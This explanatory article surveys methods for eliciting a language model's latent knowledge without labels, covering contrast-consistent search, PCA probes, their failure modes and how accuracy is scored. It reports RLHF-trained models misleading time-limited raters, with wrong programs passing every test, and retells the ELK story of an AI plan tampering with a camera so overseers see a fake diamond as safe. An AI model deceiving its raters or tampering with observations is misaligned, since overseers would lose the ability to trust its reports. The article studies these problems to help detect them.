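# What results would show that unsupervised elicitation of model knowledge works

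## What is unsupervised elicitation of a model's knowledge?

Unsupervised elicitation is the attempt to extract a language model's knowledge of the right answers to a set of questions without using any correct labels for them. Researchers want it for questions that people label wrongly or cannot label, such as whether a long series of computer commands hides an attack. Here, a model "knows" an answer if the numbers it computes while reading the question contain enough information to recover that answer, regardless of the text it then produces.

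### Why a model's answers can differ from what it knows

Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. That writing contains many falsehoods, so predicting it well sometimes means repeating them. Suppose a model has read many accurate accounts of a subject, but even more that repeat a popular misconception. When a user asks about the subject in everyday language, the misconception may be the most likely continuation, and the model will then produce it even if it also learned enough in training to distinguish the misconception from the truth.

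Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. A rater who cannot check an answer scores how convincing it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answer questions about long passages or write programs. People had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup, but barely changed correctness. Some incorrect programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote for them.

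Those raters had limited time, and the models are small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may differ for raters with more time or for larger models. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models represented the correct answers. A model can get better at defending a wrong answer without representing the correct one, in which case there is no correct answer for elicitation to recover.

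Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, attribute both kinds of error to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone would fix them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the same two reasons for wanting methods that don't need human labels, and add that the problem may get worse as people use models in fields where human feedback is less reliable.

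One way to look for a gap between what a model claims and what it knows is to question it in a different format. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares an assistant's explicit claims with an estimate of its beliefs, based on the probabilities it gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. Those probabilities are also model output, so training may have affected them along with the claims. Most of the methods in this section use the model's internal computation instead.

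### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to illustrate the general problem of extracting information that a model has but its output doesn't show. An AI system protects the diamond by operating a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The video would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly predict the tampered camera's video correctly without modelling the tampering, so information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation.

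An obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Trainers can supply reliable answers only for scenes that people fully understand, so they train the reporter on those and hope it also answers correctly for other scenes.

This hope is a case of easy-to-hard generalization. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, define it as a model's performance on hard test questions after fitting on easy ones only, with hardness mostly a matter of what people find difficult, such as the school grade of a question. "Fitting" covers solved examples in the prompt as well as actual training. They measure success against two reference points, the same model with no labels and the same model with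 labels on hard questions:

$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores on the hard test. The ratio is 100% when easy labels work as well as hard ones, and 0% when they give no improvement over asking the model without them. Easy-to-hard methods need correct labels for a different, simpler task, while unsupervised elicitation uses only unlabelled examples of the task itself.

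The problem in the vault example is that two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the predictor has computed about the vault into human terms. This can be hard because the predictor may represent what occupies each point in space, while the person asking thinks in terms of "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The other, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the video, ignoring anything else the predictor has computed, and works out what a person would conclude from seeing them.

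On scenes that people fully understand, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same training loss (the number that training tries to minimize). It isn't obvious which one training would find. If the people who supply the labels make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the other reporter does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and a hacked camera shows it still in place. The observations are identical, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, whereas a direct translator can use the predictor's information about the hack. The central difficulty in eliciting a model's knowledge is telling whether a reporter gives the model's beliefs or what a human would believe. Removing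 the human labels removes the advantage that human mistakes give the simulator, but it doesn't rule the simulator out.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training strategy that works even in the worst case, and they count a strategy as a failure once they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Burns and colleagues treat the problem as an empirical one that researchers can make progress on with current models.

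### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A model processes a text by turning it into lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. We write $\phi(x)$ for the activations for a text $x$ at one chosen place, typically the last token (word or word fragment) in one layer. $\phi(x)$ is a single list of perhaps several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions.

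A probe is a small classifier that reads this list and outputs a verdict. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations, $b$ is the constant, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". Fitting a probe does not change the model.

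In his post *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns gives two reasons why so simple a method might find something like truth. First, true text tends to continue with more true text, so a model that represents whether its input is true should predict better. Second, models often represent useful properties, such as the sentiment of a passage, as directions in their activations. He presents the existence of a truth direction as a hypothesis. The method depends on it, because a linear probe can't find a direction that separates true from false inputs unless one exists. The model must also be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must actually do so while processing it. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when both of these conditions hold.

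The ordinary way to find the direction would be to collect statements, have people mark them true or false, and fit the weights to those marks. That brings back the human labels. A contrast pair avoids them. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice with opposite answers:

- $x^+$: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$: "Are cats mammals? No"

Exactly one of these is true, and a researcher can be sure of that without knowing anything about cats. The same holds for any clear-cut yes-no question, including questions nobody can answer.

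### Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, looks for a probe whose outputs are consistent with this fact. It first builds a contrast pair for each question in an unlabelled set and records the model's activations for both halves.

The next step deals with a nuisance. The halves of a pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word, and the last word may well have the larger effect on the activations. CCS therefore computes the mean activation of all the "Yes" halves and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" halves with their own mean. (In practice it also rescales the numbers, which matters less.)

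Suppose, as a toy example, that the activation is a single number, the sum of a word part (+5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and a truth part (+1 for true, −1 for false). "Are cats mammals?" then gives 6 for the "Yes" half and −6 for the "No" half, while "Are cats reptiles?" gives 4 and −4. A probe on these raw numbers could call every "Yes" half true and every "No" half false, which is consistent but useless. The mean is 5 for the "Yes" halves and −5 for the "No" halves. Subtracting these means leaves only the truth part, which is +1 and −1 for the mammal question and −1 and +1 for the reptile question. This works because the right answer differs between the two questions. If "Yes" were the right answer to every question in the set, the means would be 6 and −6, and subtraction would remove the truth part too.

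CCS then fits a linear probe to the adjusted activations by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs. The consistency loss is

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

If "Yes" is true with probability 0.9, "No" should be true with probability 0.1, and the loss grows as the two verdicts depart from adding up to 1. On its own it has a degenerate solution, a way of scoring perfectly while finding nothing: the probe can output 0.5 for every text. The confidence loss is there to prevent this:

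$$\min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The confidence loss is small when the probe's output is close to 0 for at least one text in the pair. This loss isn't enough alone either, because a probe can bring it to zero by outputting 0 for every text, which means calling both "Yes" and "No" false. The consistency loss for such a probe would be 1 on every pair, so minimizing the sum of the two losses rules out the trivial solution to each.

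Here is the arithmetic for three probes on the cat question:

| Verdicts on "Yes" and "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe that favors one answer has a much lower loss. A probe that assigns 0.1 to "cats are mammals" and 0.9 to "cats are not mammals" would also have a loss of 0.01, so the loss separates answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues fit the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels.

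To answer a question with the finished probe, CCS averages its two verdicts. Both $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes", and since the fitting only encourages them to agree, they can differ somewhat:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$$

For example, verdicts of 0.8 and 0.3 give (0.8 + (1 − 0.3))/2 = 0.75. A score above 0.5 counts as "Yes" once someone has determined which group of answers is "Yes" and which is "No".

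The CCS loss does not refer to truth, so a probe can achieve a low loss by tracking any property that one half of each pair clearly has and the other half clearly lacks. The argument for CCS is that few properties other than truth behave like this. But "a person would say this is true" does, because a person who accepts that cats are mammals also rejects the opposite. A probe for that property is a human simulator in a much simpler setting. Burns acknowledges this problem in his post. He guesses that the models of the time may represent only something like what a human would say, and that superhuman models may also represent their own judgment of what is true. He suggests searching for every direction that passes the consistency test, which he expects to yield only a handful, and then using further evidence to pick the right one. The paper's experiments did not include this search.

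### The PCA probe and methods without probes

The PCA probe uses the same pairs and subtracts the means in the same way, but it doesn't use the loss. For each question, it subtracts the adjusted activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. The two texts are almost identical, so any systematic difference between their activations should mostly reflect which one is true. The difference should point one way when "Yes" is right and the opposite way when "No" is. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and the probe scores each question by where its difference falls along that direction, with zero as the dividing line. In the toy example, the differences are +2 for the mammal question and −2 for the reptile question. PCA relies on truth being the largest remaining source of variation, whereas CCS looks for consistent and confident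 predictions. Neither method determines which side of the dividing line is the true one.

A second family of methods prompts or fine-tunes the model with labels that it generated itself, without fitting a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another.

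## What claim would a successful result have to support?

ICM does well on standard benchmarks. According to Anthropic, it outperformed the chat version of Llama that Meta trained with RLHF, although that version probably wasn't trained directly on the benchmark tasks. Anthropic also used ICM's labels to train a reward model, which scores answers during RLHF in place of human raters. This reward model did better than one trained on human labels.

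Someone could cite results like these in support of three claims, each stronger than the last:

- The accuracy claim: the method gives right answers on a benchmark whose answers researchers know.
- The knowledge claim: it gives right answers because it tracks what the model knows, and not something that merely agrees with the model's knowledge on this benchmark.
- The extrapolation claim: it will keep tracking the model's knowledge on questions whose answers nobody can check.

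A benchmark score directly supports the accuracy claim, but that claim is of little use alone, because anyone who can score the benchmark already has the labels that the method is meant to work without. The knowledge claim is about why the score is high, so supporting it requires evidence that makes other explanations less likely. Nobody can test the extrapolation claim directly, since it concerns questions that have no answer key.

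Burns says in his post that the CCS results don't show that researchers can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, or that CCS can recover knowledge humans lack. He does give a reason to expect some extrapolation. Unlike a method trained on human labels, CCS never uses the fact that people know the answers, so the method can stay the same when they don't know them. But the models themselves may change. If, as Burns suspects, current models represent only what a human would say, then CCS succeeds on them by finding that feature, which will be the wrong one in later models.

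### Rival explanations of a high score

A probe that scores 90% on a benchmark may be reading the model's information about the right answers, but at least four other explanations would also account for the score.

The probe may track the model's output. A model computes its answer from its activations, so the activations contain information about what that answer will be. If the model's zero-shot answers are mostly right, a probe that predicts them will be mostly right too.

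This rival is hard to exclude for capable models because their output and their knowledge rarely differ. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from a large number of its responses, and then measures how much of that belief's predictive performance survives if the only evidence is a single stated probability. For the best models the answer is over 90%. For weak models, the stated probability is a much worse summary. (The inferred belief also comes from responses, so this measurement would miss any knowledge that never affects what a model says or does.)

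*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to find cases where the two differ. Researchers give a model some information $x$ and ask for the probability of an event, then give it the same information in a separate context and ask it to choose an action $a$. Write $\theta$ for what actually happened and $P$ for the stated probability. If $P$ really is the model's belief, and the model acts roughly rationally on it, then

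$$a \perp \theta \mid P$$

This means that once we know $P$, learning the action doesn't help us predict the outcome $\theta$. To test this, researchers fit one predictor of $\theta$ using $P$ alone and another using both $P$ and the action. If the second does better, the model has information about the outcome that its stated $P$ leaves out. The test needs the true outcomes, so it can't replace labels, but it could show where a probe that tracks the model's output should disagree with one that tracks its knowledge.

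The probe may instead track what an informed human would say. This is the human simulator again, and it scores perfectly on any benchmark that informed humans labelled correctly.

The elicited answers might also be the opinions of a simulated character. A model that predicts text by many kinds of writers has to represent what those writers think, and the prompt may lead it to simulate one of them. If that character is well informed about the benchmark's subject, its opinions will mostly be correct.

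Finally, the probe may track another salient feature that correlates with the right answers in this dataset. Probes trained with labels have this problem too. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes that were trained on factual statements labeled true or false and that generalize well to other datasets. It still warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

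### Necessary tests and gameable tests

Many tests are both necessary and gameable. A test is necessary if a method that tracks the model's knowledge would almost certainly pass it, so failing it is strong evidence that a method doesn't track that knowledge. A test is gameable if a method could also pass it under one of the rival explanations, so passing it does little to rule out that explanation.

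Whether a working method must pass a given test also depends on what the model knows. If the model doesn't know the answers to the test questions, a method that tracked its knowledge perfectly would still score badly.

Here's an example with invented numbers. Take four explanations of what a method tracks: the model's knowledge, its output, human belief, and some other feature (which can include a character's opinion). Start by giving each a probability of 25%. The method now passes an ordinary benchmark, which it would do with probability 0.9 under each of the first three explanations and 0.3 under the last. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it tracks knowledge is now

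$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)} = 0.30$$

Next comes a test made of questions on which both the model's output and human belief are wrong. A method that tracks knowledge passes with probability 0.9, and a method that tracks anything else passes with probability 0.1. If the method passes this test too, the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.9}{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.30 \times 0.1 + 0.10 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

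| What the method tracks | At the start | After passing the benchmark | After passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge | 25% | 30% | 79% |
| The model's output | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Human belief | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Another feature | 25% | 10% | 3% |

Passing more ordinary benchmarks would barely help. A method that tracks output or human belief is as likely to pass them as one that tracks knowledge, so the three explanations stay equally probable and none can exceed one third. Failure is more informative. Failing the ordinary benchmark at the start would have cut the probability that the method tracks knowledge from 25% to 10%, and failing the harder test after passing the benchmark would have cut it from 30% to about 5%.

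The 0.1 for human belief is optimistic. Somebody has to know the right answers to score the harder test, so its questions can be ones that most people get wrong, but not ones that everybody gets wrong. A probe that tracks what an informed person would say could therefore pass it. If we change the 0.1 to 0.9, the final probability for knowledge is 0.27/0.58, or about 47%, the same as for human belief. The main obstacle to the extrapolation claim is that these two explanations make different predictions only on questions that the test's designers can't answer.

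### Why a low CCS loss is not evidence of knowledge

A low CCS loss is not enough to show that a probe has found the model's knowledge. The loss measures how consistent the probe's answers are, and a perfect reader of a model's beliefs would be consistent, as Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind explains in an interview with AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. A probe for knowledge would therefore have a low loss, but many other probes might have one too.

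Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove two theorems about CCS in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. The first is that for any rule $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and gives exactly the answers in $h$.

The rule can be silly. Let $h$ be 1 for questions that begin with "Are" and 0 for all others. The probe in the proof outputs $h$ on the "Yes" half of each contrast pair and $1 - h$ on the "No" half. For "Are cats mammals?" that means 1 and 0, and for "Is the sun a star?" it means 0 and 1. In general,

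$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min(h,\, 1 - h)^2 = 0$$

The consistency loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to 1, and the confidence loss is zero because one of them is always 0. The averaged verdict is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h + (1 - (1 - h))] = h$, so the probe answers "Yes" to every question that begins with "Are" and "No" to the rest. A set of 1,000 questions has $2^{1000}$ possible labellings, and each has a probe with zero loss.

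Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. Under the second theorem, which covers these probes, any probe can be transformed into one that gives any answers we choose, with the same loss.

This needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1, which biases probes downwards. A probe that must output the same number for every text does best with 0.4, for example, when nothing about the problem favours 0.4 over 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrised version:

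$$\min\left(p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1 - p(x^+),\; 1 - p(x^-)\right)^2$$

Any probe can be changed to match any target labelling without changing its consistency loss or its symmetrised confidence loss, leaving aside exact ties at 0.5. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the target, we replace its outputs, $a$ and $b$, with $1 - a$ and $1 - b$. The consistency loss stays the same because $(1 - a - b)^2 = (a + b - 1)^2$. The symmetrised confidence loss depends only on the smallest of $a$, $b$, $1 - a$ and $1 - b$, and the replacement only reorders those four. The averaged verdict changes from $v$ to $1 - v$, so the answer flips. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a verdict of 0.85, and both losses are 0.01. The replacement outputs, 0.1 and 0.8, give the same losses but a verdict of 0.15.

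In the terms of the earlier example, a low loss is equally available under all four explanations, so observing one leaves each at 25%.

CCS's other step, subtracting the means, doesn't necessarily remove features like "begins with 'Are'". The probe in the first theorem classifies the "Yes" half as true for some questions and the "No" half as true for others, just as a truth probe does. If half of the questions begin with "Are", this pattern averages out across the "Yes" halves, so subtraction leaves it in place. A step that did remove such patterns could also remove truth. When a reader asked about this, one of the researchers replied that a linear probe can pick up the pattern only if the model represents the combination of question feature and answer word as a separate direction. The team had seen signs of this in plots of the activations but could only speculate about how common it is.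 The reader thought it would be shocking if models did it in general.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Which probe CCS learns depends on things such as the prompt, the optimizer and the model, and it could be the one for knowledge. The case for CCS therefore has to rest on experiments, and in the paper's experiments the probes often learned a feature that the researchers had planted.

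### How many truth-like features does a model have?

The theorems cover every possible labelling, whereas Burns and colleagues' argument for CCS concerns only the features a model represents. That argument could hold even though the loss permits any labelling.

In his post, Burns expects only a handful of truth-like features because few would be useful. A model reading an answer may benefit from computing whether the answer is true and whether a human would believe it. It would gain little from computing whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him. Identifying the model's beliefs among so few candidates would then take only a few bits of information, since each bit halves the number of candidates. Burns usually imagines one to three bits, and doesn't think ten bits (1,024 candidates) would be very different.

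The model's own judgment has to be among the candidates. Burns argues that it will be in future models by extending his point about true text to questions too hard for any human. Given a prompt with many such questions, each followed by its correct answer, a good enough predictor should continue with correct answers if it knows them, so representing truth would help it here too. He admits that a model might have superhuman knowledge without connecting it to sentences in this way.

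Burns also suggests a way that might distinguish a feature for the model's belief from one for human opinion. On questions too hard for people, the human-opinion feature should give outputs near 0.5, while the model-belief feature should give outputs near 0 or 1. This works only when people realize they don't know the answer. In the vault story, people watching the hacked camera would be sure that the diamond was safe, so the human-opinion feature would give a confident wrong answer.

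Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise that there are only a few candidates. A model trained on internet text has to predict what different political groups, cultures, believers in superstitions and famous people will write, so features for all of their beliefs would be useful. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency conditions to the loss wouldn't exclude them. Fabien Roger had already built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. The simulated agents needn't be human either. The DeepMind team suggests that a very capable model might represent an agent almost identical to itself, except that the agent is wrong about the point in question.

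A commenter on Burns's post described a case where there could be even more candidates. Suppose a model stores $d$ unrelated groups of facts along $d$ separate directions. A probe that reads every group correctly is consistent under negation, but so is one that reads some groups correctly and reverses the rest. There are $2^d$ ways to choose which groups to reverse, so picking out the truth takes $d$ bits. With 300 groups, that is 300 bits instead of Burns's three. The commenter thought such a neat arrangement was unlikely, but expected real models to have something like it, such as a group of facts that Democrats accept and Republicans don't.

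All of this is plausible but unproven. The DeepMind team looked for cases in which CCS found the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, and mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They thought the model might be too weak, there might be a bug, or the hypothesis might be wrong, but most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90–95% probability.

A more basic doubt is whether a model trained only to predict text has beliefs of its own. One commenter on the DeepMind work argued that such a model contains only simulations of human writers. Another answered with a story in which children go to the kitchen for cookies, not knowing that their father has eaten them all. To predict what they find, a model has to track what is real in the story separately from what the children believe, and it is simpler to do this with one general notion of reality than with a new one for every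 text. If that's right, even a pure text predictor has something to elicit, although it may be hard to separate from what is true within a given story.

### What evidence would help

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report with the vault story, thinks the choice between supervised and unsupervised methods matters less than Burns suggests. In a comment on Burns's post, he argues that the core question is how simply a model represents truth. If truth is a single direction in the activations, then "answer honestly" is a much simpler rule than almost any of the ways to cheat, and a supervised method that favours simple rules should find it too. If truth is hard to decode, both kinds of method are likely to fail. He thinks it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler than whatever else would minimize the loss, at least for some time after models pass human level.

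On this view, unsupervised methods are mostly useful for validation. Christiano says that adding any available labels can only make a method more likely to work. But if the method needs the labels to perform well, we should suspect it has overfitted to them, so good performance without labels is a sign that the truth is simple to read. He isn't sure whether it's better to train on consistency and validate with labels or to train on labels and validate with consistency.

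The DeepMind team is more pessimistic. In a December 2023 forum post, based on a poll of five of the paper's six authors, they were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and 70% confident of the same for consistency-based unsupervised methods in general. They listed results that would substantially change their minds, such as a new loss whose logical structure gives a strong argument that it identifies the model's own knowledge, or a demonstration from the model's inner workings that the model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the paper, Varma (2024) also recommends looking for such structural differences.

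There is a little evidence that such differences exist. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares its truth probe with a probe trained to recognize plausible-sounding falsehoods that people of a past era believed, and finds that the two probes' directions are nearly at right angles. The model apparently represents "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true". But the researchers needed labels to find both directions, and an unsupervised method that found the same two would still need some way to tell which one represented truth.

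The last item on the DeepMind list is an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovers include the model's own knowledge. The team describes this as one of its main disagreements with Burns and colleagues, who in the team's view have given no evidence that the model's knowledge is included. High accuracy doesn't provide that evidence, because a simulated person and the model could both agree with the human labels on nearly every question in a benchmark.

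## How should accuracy be scored when the method uses no labels?

Researchers need labeled answers to measure an unsupervised method's accuracy. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes the usual practice for CCS, which is to use labels for scoring but not for training. This is harmless if researchers use the labels only for scoring. In many published evaluations, they also use them to make choices, such as which group of answers counts as "true" or which layer the probe reads. A user without labels can't make those choices the same way, and so may get lower accuracy than the published figure.

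### Choosing the sign

CCS and PCA probes sort answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. Burns and colleagues score each test set both ways and report the higher accuracy, which can't be below 50%. For example, if a probe gets 30% of the answers right, they report the 70% it would get with its answers reversed.

For a method that flips a coin on every question, the gain is small. Chance puts the number of right answers a little above or below half, and the rule counts either deviation as a success. On $n$ questions the expected score is about

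$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

This is 52.0% for 400 questions, the size of most of their test sets, and 52.8% for 200, the size of the smallest.

The gain can be much larger for a probe because its errors aren't independent. If its direction happens to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, the probe will get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on which way the direction points. If half the probes in a batch score 75% and the other half 25%, their average is 50%, but every probe scores 75% under the rule.

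Researchers can instead choose the sign using a few labelled questions that aren't in the test set. With five such questions and a majority vote, a probe that separates the groups with 90% accuracy gets the right sign 99% of the time, so its expected score is still 89%. A probe with 60% accuracy gets the right sign only 68% of the time, and its expected score falls to 54%. The better-of-two rule therefore inflates the scores of weak probes much more than those of strong ones.

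The rule also allows a new choice of sign for every dataset. A probe that is right about film reviews and backwards about science questions would score well on both. If someone then used the sign that worked for reviews on science questions, most of the probe's answers would be wrong, and without labels nobody would notice. Canavan and colleagues warn more generally that unsupervised elicitation can fail silently.

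### Finding the sign without labels

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. It relies on the fact that joining a true statement to a false one with "and" always gives a false statement. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" in different groups. Whichever of them is true, "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is false, so the group the probe puts it in should be the false one. Joining the same two statements with "or" gives a true statement, which should land in the true group. A researcher could build hundreds of these compounds and go with the majority result. Negation can't identify the true group, because a statement and its negation would still get opposite verdicts if every verdict were reversed.

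They present this as possible in principle but don't use it in their own evaluation. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, did use conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised, though its abstract doesn't give a success rate.

The remedy works only if the probe handles compound sentences. *CCS on compound sentences* tests this on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by joining answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. CCS probes trained on single answers scored 75.9% on single answers for both models. On answers joined by "and", they scored 74.8% for Llama 2 and 75.0% for Llama 3, but with "or" they scored only 63.8% and 61.0%. The post suggests that "or" did worse because it can mean either "at least one" or "exactly one". That ambiguity wouldn't matter for the remedy, where exactly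 one of the two statements is true.

These results are encouraging for "and", but they don't show that the sign carries over from single statements to compounds. Untrained probes averaged between 55% and 65% in the same experiment, which suggests that the scoring used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy on each dataset. So a probe could have separated true compounds from false ones with its sign reversed, in which case the remedy would choose the wrong group.

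CCS's subtraction of means creates another problem. Every compound in the cats example is false by design, so subtracting the compounds' own means would remove the information about their truth. Mixing in compounds of two statements from the same group should avoid this. Even if the remedy worked perfectly, it would settle only the sign. A probe for what a person would believe would also pass, because those beliefs obey the logic of "and" too.

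### Choosing the layer, the prompt and the data

Some choices don't need labels. Burns and colleagues use the CCS loss to pick the best of their ten runs and, in models with both an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes the output, to decide which of the two to probe.

Other choices in the same paper do need labels. Burns and colleagues balance each dataset so that both answers are right equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Balancing helps CCS's subtraction of means. It also helps the zero-shot baseline, because they shift the model's threshold until it gives each answer half the time, which raises accuracy by about 5%. In an experiment on how little data CCS needs, they train on the single prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, although they still test on all the prompts.

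The layer can matter a lot. Wen and colleagues found that CCS's accuracy varies significantly between layers. When they compared it with ICM, they gave CCS the best layer and the better sign:

| Benchmark | CCS, best layer and sign | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (which of two replies is better) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

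The labels helped CCS, which scored lower than ICM, so this use of labels can't explain ICM's lead. But it makes CCS's 53% on Alpaca look like little more than guessing. If each of 32 layers produced independent random guesses on 400 questions, the best layer with the better sign would score about 56% on average. Neighbouring layers of a real model are not independent, so choosing between them would probably raise the score by less.

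Canavan and colleagues also use labels to choose both the layer and the sign. They use the layer where CCS does best on ordinary GSM8K questions for all their probes, and for the unsupervised probes they pick the sign with the higher AUROC. Their main finding, that the methods do badly on harder datasets, still stands, because using labels can only have made the methods look better. The comparison between methods is less fair, because a probe trained on easy labelled questions must keep the sign it learned from those labels, while an unsupervised probe gets whichever sign scores higher on the test.

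One way to avoid this problem is to make every choice using data that isn't used for scoring. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) predicts a model's response from its activations just before it responds. The probe has 8,192 inputs but only 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if the activations were unrelated to the response. The researchers score it on examples left out of training and choose its settings using a second split within the training examples. They also rerun the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see how it scores when the labels are meaningless.

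The same procedure would work for unsupervised probes. Researchers could repeatedly shuffle the answer key and choose the best layer and sign again each time. The average score would show how much that choice alone contributes. This baseline is easier to beat than an untrained probe scored on the real key, because shuffling also destroys the connection between the activations and the right answers.

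### What untrained probes score

Fabien Roger measured the higher baseline in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) by scoring CCS probes with their usual random starting weights, without any training. He used two of the models that Burns and colleagues had tested: UnifiedQA, trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, trained only to predict text. On some easy datasets, these random probes averaged 75% accuracy.

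Random probes average 75% here because the scoring uses the labels to choose the sign once per dataset. Reversing a random probe reverses all of its answers, and the reversed probe was just as likely to come up. So without a choice of sign, random probes must average 50%, which is 25 points lower.

Roger still found that CCS did better than a lucky random probe would. But he argues that researchers should compare their methods with random probes, because comparing them with 50% accuracy is misleading. Burns agreed in the comments, but disputed Roger's description of CCS's advantage as "not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold. He also took the random probes' success as some evidence that truth is prominent in the activations, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

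Burns and Roger both have a point about the margin. CCS removes most of the errors that a typical random probe makes, but a reader who sees 95% next to a floor of 50% will credit training with 45 points when it added only 20 over that probe. Burns's doubt about other datasets also seems reasonable, partly because Roger kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. True and false answers are easy to separate on those datasets, so random probes are likely to do well on them too. Filtering this way also uses labels, but it makes sense because we learn little from CCS failing to find answers that even a supervised probe can't find.

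Results on TruthfulQA fit this. In *CCS on compound sentences*, random probes did worse than 75% on single answers, and the floor was different for the two models:

| Model | Random probes | CCS | Supervised probe | CCS's share of the gap, from 50% | CCS's share of the gap, from the random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.2 ± 6.0 | 75.9 ± 6.0 | 97.9 ± 0.3 | 54% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 65.4 ± 4.8 | 75.9 ± 2.6 | 97.7 ± 0.4 | 54% | 33% |

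The last two columns show how far CCS gets towards the supervised probe's score. CCS does equally well on both models when measured from 50%, but it adds clearly less on Llama 3 when measured from the random floor. The spread of the random probes' scores also matters, since some will score well above their average.

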